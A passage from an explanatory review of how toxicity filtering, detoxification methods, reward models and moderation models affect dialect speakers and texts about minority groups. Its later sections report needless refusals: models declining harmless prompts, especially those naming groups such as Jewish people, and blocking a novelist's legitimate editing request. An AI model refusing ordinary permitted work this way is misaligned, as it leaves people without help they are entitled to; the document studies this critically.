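The researchers then trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Adding 4chan text initially made the models more toxic. After detoxification, however, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained only on C4. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10 per cent of the data.

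The table gives Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. The toxic texts in ToxiGen target minorities. "Steering" shifts the activations away from toxicity as the model generates text, and "preference training" uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training data and later method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
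|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no detoxification | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no detoxification | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

This is good evidence that less toxic training data doesn't always produce a less toxic product. It's weaker evidence for what a developer of a much larger model should do, because the best amount of toxic text may be different at that scale and because Perspective scored all the outputs. Releasing the weights of a model trained with added toxic text is also risky, because anyone can then run it without steering, and without steering it is more toxic than a model trained on C4 alone.

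Both studies used test texts about minorities, but only to see whether models recognised or produced toxicity. Neither measured how well the models predicted ordinary text by or about these groups. A developer could keep 4chan posts in the training data while filtering out a page about same-sex marriage, or do the reverse.

One detail in Li and colleagues' paper suggests that the confusion between groups and abuse can persist. They used Jigsaw's labelled comments to locate the toxicity direction in two of their models, then listed the 50 tokens closest to it. The list for the model trained only on C4 included "Gay". The list for a model also trained on 4chan included "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid" and "worst". Pushing a model away from such a direction might make it less likely to mention these groups at all, though the researchers didn't test this.

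### What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders could study C4 because its makers published their filtering rules, but developers now rarely disclose this much. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering training data for harmful content in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models. For Gemma, Google reported only that it had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

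New laws require some disclosure about training data. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, California required developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, including its sources and any modifications. Deleting toxic documents is plausibly a modification. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also requires a summary of training data.

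The first disclosures under California's law gave little detail about training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies described their data broadly and withheld details of specific datasets. To repeat Dodge and colleagues' analysis on a commercial model, outsiders would need the filter's exact rules and a sample of the pages it deleted.

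## Steering a trained model away from toxic text

Once a model is trained, training it a little further or intervening as it generates text takes much less computation than starting again on filtered data. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on the same model. All four made its output less toxic, but they weakened its handling of African-American English (AAE) and identity mentions more than its handling of White-aligned English (WAE).

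### Changing the weights or the activations

The simplest method, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), continues the usual next-word training on text labelled non-toxic. Each step makes the words in that text slightly more probable. Because probabilities must add up to 1, words that seldom appear in it become less probable, and the model gradually becomes less likely to produce the abuse it learned earlier. A dialect that is rare in the non-toxic text can become less probable in the same way. When Gehman and colleagues applied DAPT to GPT-2 using the non-toxic part of a collection of web pages, the model's probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23.

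Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, describe PPLM, a method that alters a model's activations before it chooses each token, without changing its weights. The model processes the text so far, and a small classifier uses the activations to estimate how likely the text is to be toxic. PPLM then computes the gradient, which shows how to change the activations to lower that estimate fastest, and shifts them slightly in that direction. It repeats this three to ten times. The model then recalculates the probabilities for the next token from the altered activations and samples a token from them.

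Without a safeguard, this soon produces nonsense that the classifier still scores as harmless. PPLM therefore limits how far the new probabilities can move from the original ones, and blends the two before drawing a token. The whole process is slow, taking 14 seconds per output in Gehman and colleagues' test, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2.

Because PPLM is slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 outputs per prompt from it, compared with 25 from DAPT, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. On non-toxic prompts, they report a lower probability of toxicity for PPLM (0.17) than for DAPT (0.23). *DExperts* (2021), which drew 25 outputs from both, reports 0.52 for PPLM and 0.36 for DAPT.

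### Reweighting the next word

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) introduced a method in *GeDi* that is more than 30 times faster than PPLM. They train a second, smaller language model on comments that each begin with a code for "toxic" or "non-toxic". This model can then estimate how probable any next word is in each kind of comment. Suppose "stupid" is nine times as probable in a toxic comment as in a non-toxic one, and the text so far fits both kinds equally well. If the text continues with "stupid", the probability that it is non-toxic is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

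GeDi combines this estimate with the main model's own probability for each word *x*:

new probability of *x* ∝ P(*x*) · P(non-toxic | *x*)^*w*

The strength *w* determines how much the second model affects the result. The program then divides each product by the sum of the products for all words, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model must continue "My brother is" with one of three words. The second model learned from comments in which "gay" often appeared in abuse, so it gives that word only a 0.5 probability of being non-toxic.

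| Next word | Main model's probability | P(non-toxic) | New probability, *w* = 1 | New probability, *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 50% | 0.9 | 73% | 91% |
| gay | 30% | 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
| stupid | 20% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.05% |

At a strength of 1, the product for "gay" is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 24 per cent of the three words' total of 0.62. At a strength of 3, the product is 0.30 × 0.5³ = 0.0375, which is 9 per cent of the new total of 0.402. The stronger setting almost eliminates the insult, but it also increases the effect of the second model's mistake about "gay".

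In their own test, Krause and colleagues trained the second model on Jigsaw's labelled comments and had people rate 100 outputs from each system. With GeDi, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. The test didn't compare dialects or examine identity mentions, so GeDi may have side effects that it missed.

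### Choosing among finished outputs

A developer can also have the model write several outputs and keep the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. The method requires no access to the model's weights or activations, but it fails when nearly everything the model writes is toxic. If 90 per cent of the continuations of a prompt are toxic, ten outputs will all be toxic about 35 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-2 write ten outputs, found that the method reduced toxicity poorly because the model rarely continued a toxic prompt with non-toxic text.

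### What detoxification did to GPT-2

Xu and colleagues applied all four methods to GPT-2 medium, a long-outdated model with 345 million weights. Their toxicity labels came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that Jigsaw published in 2019. They left out comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of raters had called toxic, because the raters disagreed too much. This removed disputed comments that most raters considered harmless, but a comment that 60 per cent of raters called toxic stayed in the data as toxic. If comments in AAE or about minorities were disputed unusually often, this step may have worsened the bias in the labels.

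To compare dialects, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). Each pair has a tweet in AAE and a version in standard English with the same intended meaning, which they treat as WAE. They also collected 1,000 tweets that contained identity terms such as "lesbian", "mexican" and "muslims", and used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets. Anybody could have written these tweets, so they test how well a model handles text about minorities rather than text by minorities.

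The researchers first measured perplexity. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity mentions. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell by about half for WAE tweets and by more than three quarters for tweets with identity mentions.

Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on WAE tweets. When Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi's detoxification, this ratio rose to almost 400.

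A few words with a probability close to zero can raise perplexity enormously, so the increase doesn't mean the model became hundreds of times less useful to AAE speakers. In the example above, a strength of 30, which is GeDi's default, would leave "gay" with a probability of about 1 in 76 million, and one such word in a 20-token tweet would more than double the tweet's perplexity. Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 in their main perplexity comparison because the default made perplexity almost infinite.

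Output selection filters finished outputs without changing the model's probabilities, so Xu and colleagues report no separate perplexity for it. But Welbl and colleagues proved that such a filter can be severely biased while hardly raising the loss.

To test whether people would notice the difference, Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a continuation by ordinary GPT-2 with one by a randomly chosen detoxified version. They judged which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the subject and which better matched the prompt's style.

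Detoxified models wrote worse after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts on all three measures of quality. The difference was largest for staying on topic, because every detoxified model tended to change the subject after an AAE prompt. When judging relevance, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. Even with both dialects combined, more than 80 per cent found GeDi's text less relevant than ordinary GPT-2's.

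In one pair of prompts, the speaker confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". But besides the difference in dialect, the AAE prompt contained a form of the n-word, which toxicity classifiers score very highly, where the WAE prompt had "guy". We can't tell which difference changed GeDi's output.

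The comparison was also small, with 100 prompts spread over four methods, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the crowdworkers spoke AAE. But the perplexity results, which don't depend on the crowdworkers' judgement, show a gap in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English may have to switch to White-aligned English to get useful answers from a detoxified model. They also worry about models that avoid discussing minorities, and cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

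### Biased labels or a change of medium

Xu and colleagues blame the labels because all four methods depend on them. DAPT trains only on comments labelled non-toxic, while PPLM, GeDi and output selection use a model trained on the labels to recognise toxicity. If those labels link AAE and identity mentions to toxicity, each method will steer the language model away from both. Replacing PPLM with GeDi wouldn't help, and applying either more strongly would make the problem worse.

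This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Another possible cause of their results is that the labelled texts were comments and the test texts were tweets. A model trained further on comments will probably get worse at predicting tweets even if every label is right. Xu and colleagues think this accounts for part of the increase in perplexity on harmless WAE tweets, but they don't estimate how much.

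The change of medium may also explain some of the gap between dialects. Comparing AAE tweets with WAE tweets rules this out only if both differ equally from the comments, and AAE tweets probably differ more. For DAPT, the researchers could have checked by training another copy of GPT-2 on a random sample of both toxic and non-toxic comments. Any gap in this copy could not have come from selecting comments by their labels.

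*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) instead used the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about people and religions as prompts, so dialect played no part. It compared DAPT with reinforcement learning, in which GPT-2 writes texts and a classifier rewards the non-toxic ones. To reduce bias, the researchers also trained this classifier to recognise which groups a comment mentions.

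| Subject of the prompts | Perplexity, GPT-2 | After DAPT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 83.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Latino Americans | 81.1 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Men | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Women | 71.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Religion | 71.2 | 77.3 | 95.1 |

DAPT raised perplexity by 13 per cent for women and 3 per cent for men, and by 11 per cent for Latino Americans and 5 per cent for European Americans. Xu and colleagues found differences in the same direction, but far larger ones. The paper reports perplexity on text that the models generated, so we can't compare its figures directly with those for tweets that people wrote. Reinforcement learning did better than DAPT for every ethnic group, which suggests that a less biased classifier helps. But reinforcement learning did much worse for religion, where perplexity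 rose by a third.

### The 2026 replication study

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated an experiment with DExperts, a steering method similar to GeDi. DExperts uses one small model trained on non-toxic comments and another trained on toxic ones. It makes a word more likely if the first model gives it a higher probability than the second does, and less likely otherwise.

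The method worked very well by the study's own measure. DExperts reduced the share of GPT-2 small's responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective from 4.2 per cent to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice about minorities without slurs, 1.5 per cent of the outputs still reached that score. DExperts also increased the time per output from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

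Surana and colleagues interpret the 1.5 per cent as a weakness against subtle hate speech. However, they let the model write 30 tokens for ToxiGen prompts and 20 for the others, and a longer text has more chances to be toxic. They also give no ToxiGen result for GPT-2 without DExperts. Since ToxiGen prompts name minorities, some of the high scores may be false positives.

The study shows even less about how DExperts affects harmless text. It reports neither perplexity nor human ratings of quality, although the researchers had to reduce the method's strength and penalise repetition to make the output more natural. They did not test it on harmless AAE or on harmless statements about minorities, even though ToxiGen contains many such statements. That test would have been especially useful because the two small models were trained on the same Jigsaw collection that Xu and colleagues used. The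 researchers acknowledge that Perspective wrongly flags AAE, but they used no other measure of toxicity. A model that never produced AAE could have had the same perfect result on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Carrying detoxification into other languages

Developers have the most labelled text in English, so they would like to detoxify a model in one language and have the effect carry over to others. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of sentences, one toxic and one a neutral rewording. They trained each model further on 300 neutral sentences in a single language, then had it complete toxic and neutral sentences in seven languages.

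The table shows averages across the test languages for Aya Expanse 8B, one of the paper's four models. Toxicity is the average Perspective score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training language | Toxicity after toxic sentences | Toxicity after neutral sentences | Perplexity on neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.5 | 35.0 |
| Spanish | 12.6 | 11.7 | 123.0 |
| German | 13.7 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
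| Arabic | 20.7 | 15.1 | 29.6 |
| Russian | 22.6 | 11.9 | 35.1 |
| English | 25.0 | 21.0 | 41.1 |
| Chinese | 31.3 | 23.7 | 32.9 |
| Hindi | 32.6 | 22.7 | 35.3 |

Only training on Spanish or German substantially reduced the model's toxicity after toxic sentences, while training on English, Chinese or Hindi increased it. After neutral sentences, the model became more toxic whichever language it had trained on, and training on English doubled its toxicity score. Training on Spanish reduced toxicity the most after toxic sentences but more than tripled perplexity on neutral text. An older model, mT5-large, became less toxic after toxic sentences in all seven languages, whatever the training language, so the outcome depends heavily on the model.

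Unlike Surana and colleagues, Beniwal and colleagues checked harmless text, but they didn't separate it by dialect or by the groups it mentions. A model could do well on neutral German sentences overall and still fail on German sentences about Muslims. Perspective was their only measure of toxicity, so they couldn't tell a real increase in abuse from an increase in words that Perspective scores too harshly in a particular language.

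They find that detoxification carries over best between languages with similar scripts and a large share of the model's original training data. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) likewise found that a language's share of the training data predicted how well the effect carried over better than how similarly the model represents sentences in the two languages. Speakers of languages with little web text can therefore expect the least benefit. They may also lose more. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* warns that detoxification can push a model's writing in these languages towards a generic, formal or English-like style.

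*AraDetox* (2026) compares two ways of rewriting harmful Arabic posts to remove abuse: putting them into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, or keeping them in dialect. Three automatic sentiment models classed between 72 and 75 per cent of the original posts as negative. Rewriting in the standard language reduced this share more, while rewriting in dialect kept more of the original emotion and criticism. The difference in negativity may arise only because the sentiment models score formal Arabic as calmer. But if it is real, a tool that always answers in the standard language would soften a dialect speaker's complaint as well as remove the insults.

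## Refusals and moderation models in today's assistants

Developers usually combine several methods to keep an assistant from producing toxic text. They train it to favour acceptable answers, write rules for what it may say, and often add a moderation model, a language model that checks users' requests and the assistant's answers against a content policy. Suppose a Black novelist asks an assistant to edit a scene in which two friends greet each other with the n-word. The moderation model may block the request before it reaches the assistant. If it doesn't, the assistant's training may lead it to refuse. If the assistant does edit the scene, the moderation model may still withhold the result. In each of these cases, the novelist gets no help and may not find out why.

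### Reward models and African-American English

Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. People choose the better answer, or a language model chooses by applying written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer to a prompt. The chosen answer should get the higher score. Finally, they adjust the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher. A bias in the reward model can therefore reach the assistant, much as a toxicity classifier's errors reach a model trained on filtered text.

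Some developers train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The trained model can still rank answers by how much training changed their probabilities. If training doubled one answer's probability and halved another's, the first ranks higher.

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models of both kinds on African-American English (AAE). They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used 20 rules of grammar and pronunciation to turn the texts into AAE. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

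All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the question about the PIN was in standard English, but in AAE it favoured an answer that gave the number. Another favoured a sympathetic reply to somebody who asked where to have a sick dog put down, but when the answers were in AAE it favoured "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Mire and colleagues think a shortage of AAE in the preference data is part of the cause.

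The reward models also gave AAE versions of answers lower rewards than standard English versions, but this result depends heavily on the rules used to translate the answers into AAE. Students who speak AAE had rated texts made with these rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured White-aligned English, nine favoured AAE and two had no clear preference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models aren't designed to score, so neither test settles whether the models penalise AAE itself.

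In the machine-translated data, every reward model scored WAE answers higher than AAE answers, even when the prompt was in AAE. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in WAE. Whether this harms them depends partly on what they want from an assistant, but a reward model that picks worse answers to their questions is harder to defend.

### Rules that a moderation model must interpret

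A classifier such as Perspective has its standard built into its weights, but many moderation models receive a policy in ordinary language and apply it to each text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several of these policies. The policy for Meta's Llama Guard 3 prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". OpenAI's Omni-Moderation covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on traits such as race, religion and caste. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma names racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group.

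These rules don't clearly settle whether the novelist's scene is acceptable. The friendly greeting demeans nobody, so it seems to comply with Llama Guard's rule. It contains a racial slur, but under ShieldGemma's policy it may also count as a positive reference to a group. A rule against demeaning people also doesn't specify whether to judge the word "coloured" by South African or British usage. In such cases, the model's judgement depends on what it learned in training.

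### Harmless text about social groups

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) measured how often five moderation services wrongly flag text about nine groups. The services were Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation tools, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. They ran about 544,000 short online texts through the services, along with 23,722 longer texts that resemble what people write with AI, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They treated a summary as harmless if the film's or episode's age rating allowed viewers of 13 or 14.

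For services that return a yes-or-no flag, their measure is

speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

Claude, for example, wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of all the harmless longer texts and 24.7 per cent of those about men, a ratio of about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that texts about the group were wrongly flagged at the average rate. For Google's tool and Perspective, which return scores, the researchers instead compared the median scores of harmless texts. The table shows the worst-affected group for each service.

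| Service | Short online texts | Ratio | Longer texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT | 1.58 | Men | 1.22 |
| Google | Non-Christian religions | 1.20 | Non-Christian religions | 3.58 |
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people | 2.33 | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Claude | White people | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |

Marginalised groups were not always the worst affected. In the short texts, harmless comments about women, LGBT people and non-Christian religions were generally more likely to be wrongly flagged than those about men, straight people and Christians, but comments about white people were often as likely to be flagged as those about other ethnic groups. The pattern was mixed in the longer texts. Violence was the most common theme in the summaries that most services wrongly flagged, so the high figures for men may be due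 more to violence in action films than to the mention of men.

The services also made different mistakes about different groups, which a single toxicity score would not show. They were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about either gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

Proebsting and colleagues used Jigsaw's template sentences, which differ only in the identity they mention, to separate the effect of a group's name from that of the rest of a text. OpenAI had trained its moderation model on similar templates, and the model's wrong flags almost disappeared for most groups. But they were still 3.6 times as common as average for LGBT terms and 1.8 times as common for terms such as "straight".

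Perspective had the most even results, which Proebsting and colleagues credit to Jigsaw's long work on this bias. The comparison also favoured Perspective because it looks only for toxicity, while the other services also look for things such as violence or self-harm and so have more ways to flag a harmless plot. These results describe services from 2024, but they are still a warning to websites now replacing Perspective, because a newer type of model doesn't automatically treat groups more evenly.

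What happens to a text can depend on which moderation system is used. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems the same constructed hateful sentences about many groups. Results varied less across systems for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education, personal interests and class.

### Five models and sixty language varieties

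Moderation models can also judge the same statement differently when its language changes. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) started with 380 English sentences from ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They used software to produce versions in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including 24 varieties of Finnish and 11 of English. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral NeMo then rated every version.

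When a model rated an English sentence as clearly toxic, it gave the translation a lower rating in about half of all cases, most often in Kurdish and Sotho, a language of southern Africa. Speakers of these languages would therefore get less protection from abuse. Some also faced more false alarms. Qwen rated harmless sentences as more toxic in up to 59 per cent of cases in Sotho, whereas GPT-4.1 usually did so in less than 10 per cent of cases in any variety.

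Poor translation might have removed the toxicity, so the researchers had two bilingual people rate 100 English sentences and their machine translations into Bengali. Neither rater saw both versions of the same sentence. The average ratings were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.46, which suggests that translation into Bengali preserved the toxicity. Nobody made the same check for Sotho or Kurdish, where the largest changes occurred.

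GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across languages, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings, but its ratings were the furthest from the human ones, with a score of 0.57. The human ratings were for the English originals, and Šuppa and Kopčan found that local raters often disagree with English ones about the same text. If a statement is more insulting in one country than another, a model that rates it the same everywhere is wrong but would still score higher on this test of consistency.

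### Needless refusals

An assistant may also refuse a harmless request when no moderation model is involved. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

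| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused far more harmless prompts than Llama and still gave many more harmful answers. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without frequent needless refusals. Two of the 21 models, one Llama and one Qwen, judged the answers. They largely agreed about needless refusals but agreed much less about which answers were harmful, so the first column is more reliable than the second.

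Refusals also depended on which group a harmless prompt mentioned. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 per cent of all harmless prompts, but 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos. When one user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama 3 8B declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory. The old classifiers made a similar mistake with "I'm a gay man". Greater caution about a group's name also didn't protect every group better. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9 per cent of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any model and group.

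Older filters penalised both AAE and identity mentions, but newer assistants may treat the two differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, he gave no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English. The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

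The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in AAE, they refused almost nothing, and their answers were closer to the original Wikipedia text than their answers to standard English instructions. However, these answers were also more negative, particularly about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has taught the models to react to explicit identity words but not to dialect. Their test put one artificial sentence of AAE in front of text in standard English, so it can't show how the models would respond to a long message by an AAE speaker, or to one that contained the n-word.

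Needless caution can affect different groups depending on the model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how often models refused requests that came with a biography of an invented user. Among current commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 per cent of these requests and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 per cent. Claude refused white users most often, at 22.0 per cent. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often, at 43 per cent, and refused conservatives 1.6 times as often as liberals.

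In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts about social groups in English but none of the prompts with the same meaning in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 was probably reacting to particular English words. Swahili speakers therefore get more help from it, but probably also less protection if it misses hostile Swahili prompts for the same reason.

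### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be friendly or hostile. Chance and Chang tested eight systems, with Perspective as a baseline, on the 300 posts from *IYKYK* that insiders had labelled. Four are moderation models: Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The others are the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and several are small, so the results don't show how the best current models perform.

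The models had to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. General-purpose models could answer directly. For the moderation models that couldn't, Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory" and no flag as "reclaimed". They compared the results with the majority view of the insiders.

The models' agreement with insiders ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level. It was highest for the b-word, whose reclaimed use is widespread, and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 did better than chance, at 0.04. Insiders considered the slur reclaimed in about 59 per cent of the posts, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

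WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. Its developers designed it mainly to check what people ask a chatbot to do, and these were social media posts. The result is therefore more a reason not to reuse it for moderating posts than evidence that it works poorly for its intended purpose. Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. This is harder to excuse because its policy prohibits demeaning people, which friendly uses of these words don't do.

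When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This improvement can be misleading, because the change lowered violation scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. For posts containing the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. If a friendly post and an abusive one both contained the n-word and scored 0.60 before the change, they would score about 0.45 and 0.47 after it. Both would fall below the threshold of 0.5, so ShieldGemma would miss the abuse.

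This leniency raised F1 because most of the posts were reclaimed. A program that called every post reclaimed would find all the reclaimed ones and be right 59 per cent of the time, giving an F1 of (2 × 0.59 × 1) / (0.59 + 1), or 0.74. That is higher than ShieldGemma's improved result, even though the program would never catch any abuse.

Definitions also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The systems that explained their answers began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and made fewer specific observations about the posts. "Reclamatory" even became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

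The comparison between prompts is flawed, however. The insiders labelled each post on the assumption that its author was also an insider, but only the longer prompt for general-purpose models included this assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the information about the author, not from the definitions. Llama Guard and WildGuard never received this information, so their results have the same problem. When the *IYKYK* raters assumed that an outsider had written the posts, more than half of their answers favoured reporting them, so there is some reason for a system to be strict when it has no information about the author.

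The labels are also uncertain, because the insiders agreed little on whether a slur was reclaimed and, if so, which kind of reclamation it was. Chance and Chang merged the two kinds into one label, which may have removed some of this disagreement, but even an expert reader would probably not have matched the majority closely. The audit is therefore good evidence that these systems can't reliably tell friendly uses of slurs from hostile ones, but weaker evidence that they are much worse at it than a single insider would be.

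Newer models probably know more slang, but they can still give too much weight to single words. For example, Yue and Vance recently found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged harmless comments because they contained "you", although this case doesn't involve slurs.

### Understanding in-group speech and producing it

An assistant can understand a reclaimed slur without using one itself. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model should not use reclaimed slurs because it has no identity and so can't belong to the group that reclaimed the word. This rule is plausible for an assistant's own speech. If it greets a gay user with the f-slur, the user can't take the word as a sign of shared experience, because there is none. But the argument doesn't justify mistaking a user's friendly message for abuse, because an assistant doesn't need an identity to understand the message.

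The argument is also weaker when the assistant writes on somebody's behalf. In the novelist's scene, the speakers are two fictional friends and the author is Black. A white copy editor could correct their dialogue without pretending to be an insider, and it's hard to see why an assistant could not. An outsider could claim to be a novelist to get abusive text, but the assistant can often judge that risk from the scene. A ban on the word would also stop the novelist, and it would not prevent abuse that contains no slurs.

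A dialect such as AAE is an ordinary way of speaking, not a set of insults, so some people might welcome an assistant that talks as they do. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They received suggestions in standard English for one video and in AAE or queer slang for the other, and could accept each suggestion or answer without it.

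AAE speakers accepted slightly more suggestions in standard English. They also trusted that assistant more, found it less frustrating and clearly preferred it overall. Speakers of queer slang had no significant preference and trusted both assistants about equally. They felt more of a personal connection with the one that used slang, but it also frustrated them more. (The paper's abstract suggests that they relied more on standard English, but that difference was not statistically significant.)

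Participants within each group disagreed, so a single rule would suit neither group. One speaker of queer slang enjoyed "being called diva", while another thought the assistant was mocking LGBT people. Some AAE speakers found the AAE assistant relatable, but others called it unnatural, and one objected to such language particularly if the programmer wasn't Black. Several associated standard English with competence, which may reflect the prejudice against AAE that its speakers face.

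These results make it less clear that reward models harm AAE speakers by favouring answers in standard English, since many speakers may prefer those answers. It is still a fault if a reward model judges answers less accurately because they are in AAE. GPT-4 had written the experiment's AAE and slang phrases in advance, and although other people had confirmed which variety the phrases belonged to, participants complained that the slang was constant and exaggerated. The assistants also used it uninvited, in a factual quiz, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an assistant that used their dialect only when they asked for it.

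## Methods that do not assume one standard

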